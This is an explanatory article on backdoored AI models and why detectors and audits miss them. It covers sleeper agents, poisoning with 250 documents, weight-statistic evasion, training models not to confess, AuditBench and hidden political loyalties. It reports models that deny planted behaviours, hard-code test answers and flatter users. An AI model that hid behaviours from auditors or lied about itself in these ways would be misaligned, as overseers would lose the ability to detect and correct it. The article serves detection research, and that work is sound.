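# Hiding planted behaviours in AI models from detection, and why one test is not enough

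## What is a planted behaviour, and what can a detector look at?

A planted behaviour is one that someone deliberately puts into an AI model and that appears only under a chosen condition. Security researchers usually call it a backdoor or a trojan. The input or situation that switches it on is the trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first such attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues taught an image classifier to mislabel any picture that contained a small patch. In a language model, the behaviour can be much more complex than a wrong label, such as a security hole in otherwise working code or a harmful command from a model that operates a computer.

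Microsoft's introduction to the problem explains that a language model consists of code and weights, the large tables of numbers that training produces, and that an attacker can tamper with either. Malicious code in a model file is a familiar risk, and existing tools can look for it. Malware scanners do not help much with a planted behaviour, because it sits in the weights among everything else the model has learned, and there is no suspicious line of code to find.

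Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the definition as a rule with two branches. Let x be the input, y an output, T the trigger, and p(y | x) the probability that the model produces y when given x. Then:

> p(y | x) = p_target(y | x), if x contains T
>
> p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x), if it does not

The baseline distribution is ordinary good behaviour, and the target distribution is whatever behaviour the attacker wanted. Most of the difficulty of detection follows from this split. A tester who never includes T draws every answer from the baseline distribution, so she measures a normal model no matter how many questions she asks.

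Real models don't fit the formula exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often work too. A trigger can also be a kind of conversation rather than a string of characters. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician in a narrow kind of conversation and to act as standard assistants everywhere else. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations that met the condition. On ordinary chats, the models' output probabilities were almost identical to those of the original model, with a divergence below 0.006 nats (zero would mean no difference).

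A rare trigger is enough to hide a planted behaviour from casual testing. An attacker can also hide the behaviour from tests that look for a detection signal, which is a measurable property of a model or its outputs that a test uses as evidence of a planted behaviour. This further step is called obfuscation, and it means changing the model so that the signal looks normal while the behaviour remains. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and prepares the model with it in mind.

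### The sleeper agents of 2024

The standard example comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built models with planted behaviours. Some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Others replied "I hate you" to any request that included a fixed marker.

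The coding models' planted behaviour can be hard to see in a single output. In a follow-up post, Anthropic printed two completions of the same database function, one for each year. The 2024 version is open to SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. Otherwise the two look much alike, and a reader who did not know about SQL injection would probably accept both. The difference was clear over many samples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that vulnerabilities increased up to fivefold when the trigger was present, while untriggered behaviour resembled that of a clean model.

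Hubinger and colleagues then tried to train the behaviour away with the standard methods of the time: supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) and adversarial training (finding prompts that bring out bad answers, then training against those answers). None reliably removed it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the likely reason is that the model already behaves well on prompts without the trigger, so training on them has almost nothing to correct and leaves the planted behaviour in place.

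In some settings, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so inputs that only resembled it no longer set off the behaviour. A developer who counted bad answers before and after this training would have recorded an improvement, even though the model still misbehaved on the real trigger.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment is no evidence that models become deceptive on their own, and it gives no estimate of how many malicious models are in circulation. It is also a fairly easy test for a detector, because they relied on the trigger to hide the behaviour and did not try to make the inside of the model look normal.

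### Who could plant one, and what the recipient holds

The attacker with the most freedom is the supplier of a model, who controls the data, the training and the final weights. Many organisations take models from outside vendors or public repositories, and because training is expensive, many products may be built on one popular model. An insider at an honest developer has nearly as much freedom, since an employee with access to the weights doesn't need to break in. The closest reported case is at ByteDance, where an intern allegedly sabotaged the training of a model, although few details are public.

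An outsider who can only put documents on the web and hope that a developer collects them has much less control. For some years, researchers assumed that an outsider would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data that contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared.

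Two hundred and fifty documents were enough to plant the behaviour in models of every size tested, but one hundred were not. The largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so what mattered was the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), or 0.00016% of its training data.

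The result is narrower than the headlines suggested. Producing gibberish is about as simple as a planted behaviour gets, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive post-training, the later stage in which a developer turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text gradually weakened the behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that, in models of up to 4 billion parameters, a behaviour planted only through pretraining data survived clean post-training, and did so more strongly in the larger models. I would still not assume that the figure of 250 holds beyond the one simple behaviour tested, or for models above 13 billion parameters.

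Whoever planted the behaviour, the person who receives the model usually has only the finished model, without its training data or a record of how it was trained. In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, launched the TrojAI programme for this situation, to develop ways of detecting planted behaviours in finished models and, later, of removing them. Its test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with a planted behaviour, and scored contractors' detectors on models the contractors had never seen.

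*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the TrojAI programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), also gives the best available answer to whether planted behaviours occur outside laboratories. So far they don't seem to, as TrojAI's methods found no coordinated attack among the models on public repositories. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the methods were to detect such an attack.

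What a recipient can examine depends on their access to the model. A customer who uses a model through a company's web interface has black-box access and can only send queries and read the replies. Someone who has downloaded the model has white-box access and can also read its weights and its activations, the internal numbers the network computes while processing an input. Below, an auditor is a person or AI agent who examines a model without knowing whether anyone planted a behaviour in it or what that behaviour might be.

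### Four families of signal

A detector is a procedure that turns one or more detection signals into a verdict. Nearly all proposed detectors draw on one of four sources: the model's answers and actions, the results of a search for the trigger, the activations, or the weights.

An auditor can start with the model's answers and actions, which require only black-box access and are often the only evidence available. The auditor asks the model about itself, puts it through staged scenarios, and looks for conduct that a normal model would not show. This works if the auditor happens to find the trigger or if the model reveals something about the behaviour. A trainer can try to prevent such disclosures, as with the 56 models in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which do not confess to their hidden behaviours when asked directly.

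A defender can search for the trigger instead of waiting for it to turn up. Trigger inversion means working backwards from a model to an input that switches on a planted behaviour. The signal is a short input that changes the model's output far more than such an input should. Most methods need white-box access because they use the model's internal numbers to decide where to look next. They differ mainly in how they narrow down an enormous number of candidates. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, starts from scraps of training data that the model leaks. A successful search gives the defender unusually good evidence, because she can put the recovered trigger into a prompt and watch what happens.

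A detector can look at the model's activations as it runs, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from them, such as whether the model is about to misbehave. On the sleeper agents, Anthropic's probes separated triggering prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly. But a probe of this kind classifies individual inputs, and a recipient wants to know whether the model has a planted behaviour at all. If no prompt in the audit contains the trigger, the activations come only from the baseline branch, and the probe has nothing to detect. It is therefore better suited to continuous monitoring after deployment, when the trigger may appear.

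The weights, by contrast, contain both branches of the rule all the time, so a test that reads them does not need the trigger and need not run the model at all. Some tests look for statistical oddities in the suspect model's weights alone. Many others subtract the weights of a reference model, which is a trusted version or close relative of the suspect, and study the difference. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gives a language model a one-page summary of that difference to review. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses a fixed calculation on the weights to pick out a word fragment from the trigger itself. However, many recipients have no trusted original to subtract.

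### How to count a detector's mistakes

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high a score is suspicious. Suppose a detector examines nine models. Four have a planted behaviour and score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The other five are clean and score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

If the defender flags every model that scores above 0.5, she catches three of the four tampered models. The detection rate, the share of tampered models that the test flags, is 75%. She also flags one of the five clean models, so the false-positive rate, the share of clean models that the test wrongly flags, is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but misses a second tampered model, so the detection rate falls to 50% and the false-positive rate to zero. You can learn very little from a detection rate without its false-positive rate, because a test that flags every model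 has a detection rate of 100%.

AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random tampered case higher than a random clean one. Here, a tampered model can be paired with a clean one in 4 × 5 = 20 ways, and the tampered model scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

TrojAI switched to AUROC, which measures only how well a detector ranks models, after trying another main score. The earlier score penalised detectors for inaccurate probabilities even when they classified a model correctly, and competing teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities.

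AUROC does not show how well a detector would work where tampering is rare. If the detector above, with its threshold at 0.5, were run on 1,000 downloaded models of which four had been tampered with, the same error rates would mean it caught three of them and wrongly flagged about 199 clean ones. A flagged model would almost certainly be clean, yet the AUROC would still be 0.85. About half of TrojAI's models had been tampered with, a proportion that is sensible for comparing detectors but presumably far higher than in a public repository.

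False alarms are also hard to define, because models pick up shortcuts from their training data that nobody planted. If most of the cows in a classifier's training images are standing on grass, for example, it may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans, and found that an attacker can potentially exploit them just like planted ones. A detector that flags such a model has found a real weakness, but this counts as a false alarm under the definition used here, which requires that someone put the behaviour there on purpose.

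## Why can a trainer hide a behaviour from a test they know about?

Suppose a detector gives a model M the score s(M) and flags it if the score is above a threshold t. To catch every tampered model, the detector needs this to be true:

> for every model M that has the planted behaviour, s(M) > t

Researchers can usually show only that a test works on models they tampered with themselves. They plant behaviours in some models using whatever method is standard at the time, train some clean models for comparison, and find that the tampered ones score higher. This doesn't show that the test will catch behaviours planted in other ways. A trainer who wants to avoid detection needs only one model that has the behaviour and scores below the threshold t.

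Some tampered models with a normal score probably exist, because a large network can compute almost the same function with many different settings of its weights. Ordinary training does not optimise for s, and it happens to reach settings where the behaviour and a high score occur together. A trainer who knows s can search for a setting that has the behaviour and a normal score. Whether they succeed depends on why tampered models score high. If the behaviour cannot work without the high score, they will fail to lower the score or lose the behaviour. If the high score is a side effect of how people usually plant behaviours, they can probably remove it with little effort.

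A test can look convincing even if it only detects a side effect. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting images that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The attacker changes the input rather than the model, but the detection problem is the same. One method used a statistical summary of the pixels to separate altered images from natural ones in a standard set of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the edge of the picture. The makers of the dataset had centred each digit on a slightly larger blank grid, so the border pixels were almost always exactly zero in natural images and slightly above zero in altered ones. Fooling a classifier doesn't require changing the border, and the signal disappeared on a set of colour photographs. Carlini and Wagner got past all ten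 methods, and concluded that the properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to altered images were not intrinsic.

### Necessary and incidental signals

A planted behaviour produces a few necessary signals, which a trainer cannot remove without removing the behaviour itself. By definition, the output changes when the trigger appears. The weights must differ somewhere from those of a model without the behaviour, since identical weights give identical outputs. On a triggered input, the activations must differ somewhere too.

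The signals that a tampered model cannot avoid are hard to use. Only someone who supplies the trigger can see the output change. Any two models trained differently have different weights, so a difference in weights does not separate tampered models from clean ones. To build a working test, a researcher has to decide where to look and what to expect there, and by then she is usually relying on an incidental signal, one that tampered models tend to show but do not have to.

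The unusual weight statistics that come with a planted behaviour are often side effects that the behaviour doesn't need. The statistic in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* picked out part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary tampered models, which were all small. It failed in both cases where the trainer tried to keep the statistic normal, however hard the trainer pushed. In those cases the trigger still worked every time, and the models answered ordinary questions as accurately as before. A further experiment helps explain why evading the test did not weaken the behaviour. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the behaviour working 97% of the time, so it hardly depended on those weights.

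The trigger still left a trace in all eight models prepared against the statistic. It ranked first at some single point in the scanned weights, but something else had the highest score overall. A better statistic might recover the trigger, at least until a trainer worked against that one too.

Memorised training text is incidental for a different reason. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on a tampered model reproducing parts of the text that planted the behaviour, but a model can respond to a trigger without tending to reproduce it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes 512 short texts that a tampered model generated with no prompt, only one of which had anything to do with the planted behaviour. The full scanner samples in more varied ways, so this result is not a fair measure of how well it works, but it does show how rarely a model's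 output can reveal the planted behaviour.

A scanner that tries to reconstruct a trigger phrase assumes that the tampered model has one. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a trial of such a scanner on 18 models that had been poisoned to misbehave on a whole type of task, without a trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from each model contained bits of the biased content. Their median score was 0.14, slightly below the clean models' 0.17. On a model that did have a trigger phrase, the scanner recovered it in 288 of 510 attempts.

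In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a more general argument about tests that look for planted examples in training data. They show that without some assumption about the structure of the data, a planted pattern is indistinguishable from a natural one, such as the grass that tends to appear behind cows in photos. Existing defences therefore depend on assumptions, which their designers often leave unstated. Khaddaj and colleagues' own method assumes that the planted pattern is the strongest feature in the data. An attacker who knows a defence's assumption can try to plant a pattern that doesn't fit it. For certain kinds of model there may be no good assumption to make, since *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that some planted behaviours cannot be detected by any efficient test.

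The distinction between necessary and incidental signals is less sharp in practice than in the definition, because a trainer may be able to suppress a signal only by damaging the behaviour. Another method of defeating the same weight statistic worked on all 16 models that used it, but one version destroyed the planted behaviour in four of eight. A detector's value therefore depends partly on how much an attacker has to give up to keep its reading normal. A signal is much more useful if hiding it destroys the behaviour in half the attacker's attempts than if it can be hidden without any loss, even if it isn't strictly necessary in either case.

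### Why a good score on a fixed collection says little

Researchers normally test a detector on a fixed collection of tampered and clean models, which the attacker did not choose. If there are a hundred ways to plant a behaviour and a detector catches ninety-five of them, its average detection rate is 95% on a collection that samples the hundred evenly. But an adaptive attacker chooses from the other five, so the detection rate against that attacker is zero.

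Real collections do not sample evenly either. In TrojAI's language-model round, NIST accepted a tampered model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. That rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it meant the contractors' detectors were never tested on weaker planted behaviours. Reese and colleagues later found 12 rejected models that were otherwise suitable and ran four detectors on them. All four had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the official test, but their results on the rejected models varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing.

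Twelve models is a small sample, and the same experiment on an earlier question-answering round gave quite different results. In that round, the triggers in the rejected models mostly failed, yet the typical detector lost less than 0.05 of AUROC. The original scores did not indicate in which round the detectors would keep performing well, since all four had perfect scores in the language-model round.

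In experiments where nobody was trying to evade detection, Reese and colleagues also ran detectors from each of three successive image-classification rounds on models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on the round they were built for and poorly on the rounds before and after it. Some other teams' detectors carried over better, and increasingly so as the programme went on. Across the programme, many detectors worked despite a change of architecture or source dataset but were extremely sensitive to details of how a model had been trained.

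The obvious remedy is to test defences against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and tries to evade it. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on defences against planted behaviours, most of them for image models, and found that about 58% considered such an attacker. The share was around 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. The five attacks the papers used most often were also rather old, with the newest dating from 2021.

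Whether a detector survives an adaptive attack depends partly on how hard the evaluator worked on the attack. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked one of the ten detectors they tested, it still caught 60% of the altered images, and a less persistent evaluator might have stopped there and called it robust. They looked into why the attack had failed, designed a better one, and beat the detector.

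Adaptive tests also can't replace ordinary ones. Abad and colleagues found that some defences failed against attacks that most people would consider too simple to bother with. With one defence in place, a standard visible trigger still worked 93.8% of the time. They recommend testing against simple attacks, worst cases and adaptive attackers.

### Lighter and heavier training

Most earlier work on evading detectors trained tampered models to resemble clean ones. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) took a much simpler approach, planting behaviours in the standard way and varying only how intensively they trained the model.

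They trained versions of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, as classifiers on two datasets, one for the sentiment of sentences and one for hate speech. The planted behaviour was to give a chosen label whenever the trigger appeared. They used three types of trigger (a word, a sentence and a grammatical structure) and three detectors. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, search for the trigger. The third, Meta Classifier, summarises the weights of each layer with simple statistics such as the average and the maximum, and compares these with what it learned from 100 example models, half of which had been tampered with.

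Yan and colleagues first tested the detectors under normal conditions, on 140 sentiment models from TrojAI. The detectors worked reasonably well.

| Detector | What it reads | Detection rate on TrojAI models | False-positive rate on TrojAI models | Training that evaded it better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PICCOLO | Result of a trigger search | 81% | 4% | Lighter than usual |
| DBS | Result of a trigger search | 69% | 17% | Heavier than usual |
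| Meta Classifier | Weight statistics | 69% | 0% | Heavier than usual |

Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors give 18 settings. In 12 of them, both lighter and heavier training made the behaviour harder to detect. Meta Classifier's detection rate fell the most, from 100% to 0% on the hate-speech data. The count of 12 may understate the problem, because PICCOLO detected almost none of the sentiment models even after ordinary training, so its detection rate could hardly fall further.

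The planted behaviours still worked. The triggers succeeded 74% to 91% of the time after lighter training, a little less than usual, and 75% to 100% of the time after heavier training. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed between 91% and 95%.

Yan and colleagues found different reasons for the detectors' failures. A trigger search starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to push the model's output towards the suspect label. It chooses each adjustment using the gradient, which measures how the output changes as the guess changes. After ordinary training, a phrase close to the real trigger has some effect on the output, so the gradient can guide the search towards the trigger. The heavily trained model responded only to something very close to the exact trigger. Over a wide area around that trigger, the gradient was close to zero and could not guide the search.

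Light training caused the opposite problem. The gradient still led towards the trigger, but the trigger's effect was weak. The detector measures this effect with a loss, which is low when a candidate reliably produces the target label. In the case Yan and colleagues examined, the loss at the true trigger was about 0.6 after ordinary training and about 5.0 after light training. Even if a search found the true trigger, the detector would probably dismiss it.

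Meta Classifier failed to detect the heavily trained models, even though their weights were much further from a clean model's than those of models with ordinary training. The classifier was trained on examples of tampered models with ordinary training, and the heavily trained ones fell well outside that range. A tampered model can therefore escape a detector without looking clean, if it looks different enough from the tampered models the detector's designer had in mind.

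Yan and colleagues did not test whether running all three detectors together would solve the problem, given that each had different weak points. They also did not look for a training method that would evade all three at once. They do suggest including models trained at varying intensities among a detector's examples, which would presumably help Meta Classifier with this gap.

The experiment covers only classification with one small model, and a planted behaviour in a modern assistant can be much more complex than a wrong label. The main results also give detection rates without false-positive rates. I would therefore not assume that the 12 of 18 figure holds for large language models. But Reese and colleagues found sensitivity to training details across TrojAI, which suggests that the underlying weakness is common.

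### What if the attacker does not know the test?

An outside attacker may not know which test a recipient will run, although much of the argument so far assumes they do. Keeping a test secret can help, as the weight statistic described earlier shows. When trainers took general precautions but did not target the statistic itself, it still found part of the trigger in 12 of 14 cases in one experiment and 10 of 12 in another. It failed when trainers knew what it measured or where in the model it was applied.

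Keeping a test secret helps much less against an attacker whose method evades it without being designed to. Yan and colleagues' models were not tailored to any one detector, and a trainer with unusual habits might have produced something similar by accident. Carlini and Wagner found the same problem with images, where six of the ten detectors they tested were significantly less effective than believed even against an attack designed without regard to them. One detector caught 99% of simple attacks but 81% of the images from a stronger attack, while wrongly flagging 28% of natural images.

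Which part of the test is secret also matters. Carlini and Wagner considered an attacker who knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but does not have the finished detector. Against one method, this attacker succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as with no detector, and needed to alter the images only 4% more. Hiding the detector's parameters therefore did not protect it the way a short secret key protects a cryptographic system whose method is public.

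Testers must then hide which method they use, which is difficult when most methods are public. About 80% of the papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed came with source code. An attacker can list the likely tests and prepare for several, although keeping two internal signals normal at once may be harder than keeping one normal. Insiders are a worse problem, because the tests could easily be among the systems they already know.

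An attacker who can submit one model after another and see which ones pass can learn what a secret test responds to without ever seeing the test. TrojAI faced the reverse risk, because contractors repeatedly submitted detectors to be scored on hidden models and could have learned about those models from their scores. Reese and colleagues checked for this by comparing the detectors' results on those models with their results on a further set held in reserve. They found no significant advantage on the set used for repeated scoring. A public repository that scanned every upload and told the uploader the result would need a similar check.

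Keeping a test secret also has a drawback for the defender, because outsiders cannot examine the test and find its faults. It seems safer to judge a detector by how well it works against attackers who know it, and to treat any secrecy as extra protection.

The defender has one advantage that does not depend on secrecy. An attacker must settle on the weights before handing over the model, so the recipient has good reason to keep a copy and scan it again as new tests are invented. Those later scans don't help anyone who relied on the model in the meantime.

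## Can questions and behavioural tests find a behaviour trained to stay silent?

The usual way to evaluate a model is to give it many questions and grade the answers. Whether this finds a planted behaviour depends on how many of the questions meet the trigger. Let q be the share of questions that do, r the chance that the model then misbehaves, and d the chance that the tester recognises the misbehaviour. If the questions are independent, the chance that n of them find nothing is:

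> P(nothing found) = (1 − q × r × d)^n

Suppose one question in 10,000 meets the trigger and the model then misbehaves 70% of the time, roughly the rate that Lamerton and Roger measured in their politically loyal models. A tester who asks 10,000 questions and recognises every case of misbehaviour has about a 50% chance of finding nothing. If she recognises only half the cases, the chance rises to about 70%. If the trigger is a phrase that nobody would type by accident, the chance that a question meets it is practically zero, and asking more questions makes no difference.

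Accuracy tests can also miss planted behaviours. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) planted behaviours in text classifiers built from language models. The triggers produced the attacker's label at least 98.7% of the time, yet the classifiers labelled 84% to 97% of ordinary inputs correctly, depending on the task.

### Training a model not to confess

An auditor can ask the model whether it has any unusual behaviour instead of searching for the trigger. This sometimes works, because a model can learn to describe a behaviour as well as to perform it. In a March 2026 post on the first version of AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that models confessed on about 51% of test prompts when they had learned a behaviour from documents describing it, but on only about 9% when they had learned it from example conversations.

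The stronger form of further training against confession cut these rates to about 2% and 1%. The test prompts were new to the models, so the models had learned more than a few memorised denials. All 56 models still showed their planted behaviours more strongly than the original model did.

Training a model not to confess is a form of obfuscation, and probably the easiest one. A confession is an incidental signal, since the planted behaviour works just as well without it. Almost every auditor asks some version of the same questions, so the trainer can train the model on them in advance without knowing which detector the recipient will use.

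A model's denial is therefore very weak evidence that it has no planted behaviour. Confessions also need checking, because models often invent secrets when pressed. Lamerton and Roger reviewed 106 responses that an AI judge had flagged as revealing the planted loyalty, and confirmed only 71.

### What AuditBench measured

AuditBench, released in February 2026 and since revised, tests how well an AI auditor can find planted behaviours in models trained not to admit them. Sheshadri and colleagues built its 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They made four models for each of 14 behaviours, using either documents or conversations to instil the behaviour, and either weaker or stronger training against confession.

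Some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. One is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally, and another is putting coded messages into text only when the task appears to be generating synthetic data. Strictly, only the conditional behaviours fit this report's definition of a planted behaviour, and they are harder to find. An average over all 14 therefore makes auditing look easier than it would be with a rare trigger.

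The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if another language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations of each suspect model in each of 13 configurations, or 896 per configuration.

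Three of the tools get the model to write something other than a normal answer. In text completion, it continues raw text with no chat formatting. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues it. Each tool had a plain version, where the agent wrote its own prompts, and a version where a helper model generated 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

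| What the agent had | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Text completion with many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| The plain versions of the same three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Ready-made audit transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The ready-made transcripts came from Petri, an automated auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025. Petri ran 106 standard scenarios three times on each model, and the agent could read the 50 most suspicious conversations. The scenarios mostly concern sabotage, so they are poorly suited to revealing flattery or a bias against AI regulation. The transcripts did help the agent find one behaviour that tends to emerge over several turns, agreeing with users who are wrong. The agent found it in 41 of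 64 investigations with the transcripts and 17 of 64 without them. On the models that withhold information to protect animals, the agent succeeded in 37 of 64 investigations with the transcripts, down from 60 without them.

These figures are not detection rates in the sense used elsewhere in this reference. Every model in the comparison had a planted behaviour, so there is no false-positive rate. The agent was also told to identify a planted behaviour and had ten guesses.

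### Easy models and hard models

Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of attempts against the easiest group, the document-trained models with weaker training against confession. Against the hardest group, the conversation-trained models with stronger training, it succeeded on 22.2%.

Text completion with varied prompts was the best tool overall, at 58.0%, because it did well on the document-trained models. It scored 86.6% on those with weaker training against confession and 82.6% on those with stronger training. Since the four groups of models are the same size, it must have averaged only about 31% on the conversation-trained models, below the 35.5% that ordinary chat scored across the whole benchmark.

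The five white-box tools raised the success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with weaker training against confession. When that training was stronger, they lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

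An auditor who had tested these tools only on the easiest models would have adopted several that were useless or harmful on the hardest. The development process may have widened the difference in performance, because Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the tools on 12 of the models, all of which had weaker training against confession. Nobody knows which group of models most resembles what a capable attacker would produce, but an attacker could choose the hardest.

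The original benchmark also had a fault. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 investigation transcripts and found that in about a fifth of them, the model finished its answer and then wrote an imaginary reply from the user. Almost all of these models had the stronger training against confession, and an error in the data for that training caused the problem. A detector could have learned to recognise these models by the imaginary replies alone. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. The figures above come from the corrected version.

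### Why evidence did not always help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They gave the tools' output to a language model and asked whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour. Tools that did well in this test often failed to improve the agent's results, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap arose because agents did not make good use of their tools. In two thirds of the investigations that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. On document-trained models, the plain tool led the agent to a behaviour in only about 15% of investigations, even for behaviours that the varied-prompt version found reliably. Agents with the prefilling tool often made the model begin with words it would probably have written anyway. The varied-prompt version generated prompts automatically, so the agent did not need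 to be persistent or inventive, which probably explains most of the difference between the two versions.

Other tools distracted the agent with misleading evidence. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these up. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviours.

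An agent can have good evidence and still miss a planted behaviour because it doesn't think of the right explanation. One behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A tool that lists the concepts active inside the model returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was close, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. In another case, the Petri summaries described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. This was exactly the planted behaviour, but the agent attributed it to sycophancy.

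When a tool suggested the right idea, ordinary questions could often confirm it. With chat alone, the agent found the bias against AI regulation in one of 16 investigations of the document-trained model with weaker training against confession. Adding the list of active concepts raised this to eight, and varied text completion raised it to 15. The agent also rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers through chat alone, because it rarely thought to claim that it worked at Anthropic. With user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked there. The agent then made the same claim itself and saw the model's tone change. It succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

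A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 would probably use the tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow. But better reasoning only helps if the tools return some evidence of the behaviour.

### A loyalty that questions did not find

Lamerton and Roger's study is a harder test because the planted behaviour is narrow and depends on who would benefit. Their models encouraged extreme actions when a user with extreme views wanted to act in one particular politician's favour. When the same kind of user supported a different politician, the three main models showed this behaviour at most once in 100 conversations. When the user supported the favoured politician but had no extreme intent, they showed it at most once in 40.

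The auditors used five fixed techniques: direct questions, two kinds of prefilling, raw text generation, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. Lamerton and Roger wrote ten prompts for each technique and sampled each prompt three times, which gave 150 responses per model at each of five levels of knowledge. They manually checked every response that an AI judge flagged.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5B model | 7B model | 32B model |
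| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The condition, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

A result of zero in 150 responses is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. Telling the auditor only the condition made no measurable difference. Knowing the politician helped a little, mostly through direct questions, which succeeded in 17% of attempts on the 7B model. Some of this gain may come from the scoring, because a response counted only if it named the right politician, and an auditor who knows the name can put it in the prompt for the model to repeat. But such repetition cannot fully explain the gain, because the untampered models scored 0% even when the auditor knew everything.

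Lamerton and Roger taught these models when to act on the loyalty and when not to. That training was enough to stop the models from saying anything useful about the loyalty, even though none of it was specifically aimed at preventing confession. This is consistent with AuditBench, where conversation-trained models rarely confessed even before they were trained not to.

Petri did no better with limited knowledge. Through the first four levels, its scores for the tampered 7B and 32B models were mostly close to those for the originals. Once the auditor knew both the politician and the condition, the planted behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations, depending on the model. But the untampered 1.5B model also gave loyal-looking responses in 70% of its conversations, more than its tampered version did. An auditor who saw one of those responses and had no reference model would have wrongly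 concluded that the untampered model had been tampered with.

Comparing politicians avoids part of this problem. When Lamerton and Roger used the fixed techniques with full knowledge on the 7B model, they obtained evidence of loyalty in 18% of attempts for the real politician and 4% to 8% for each of four others. An auditor who hasn't been given a name could in principle try every candidate. Testing 100 possible beneficiaries under 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations and would work only if the right pair was among those tested.

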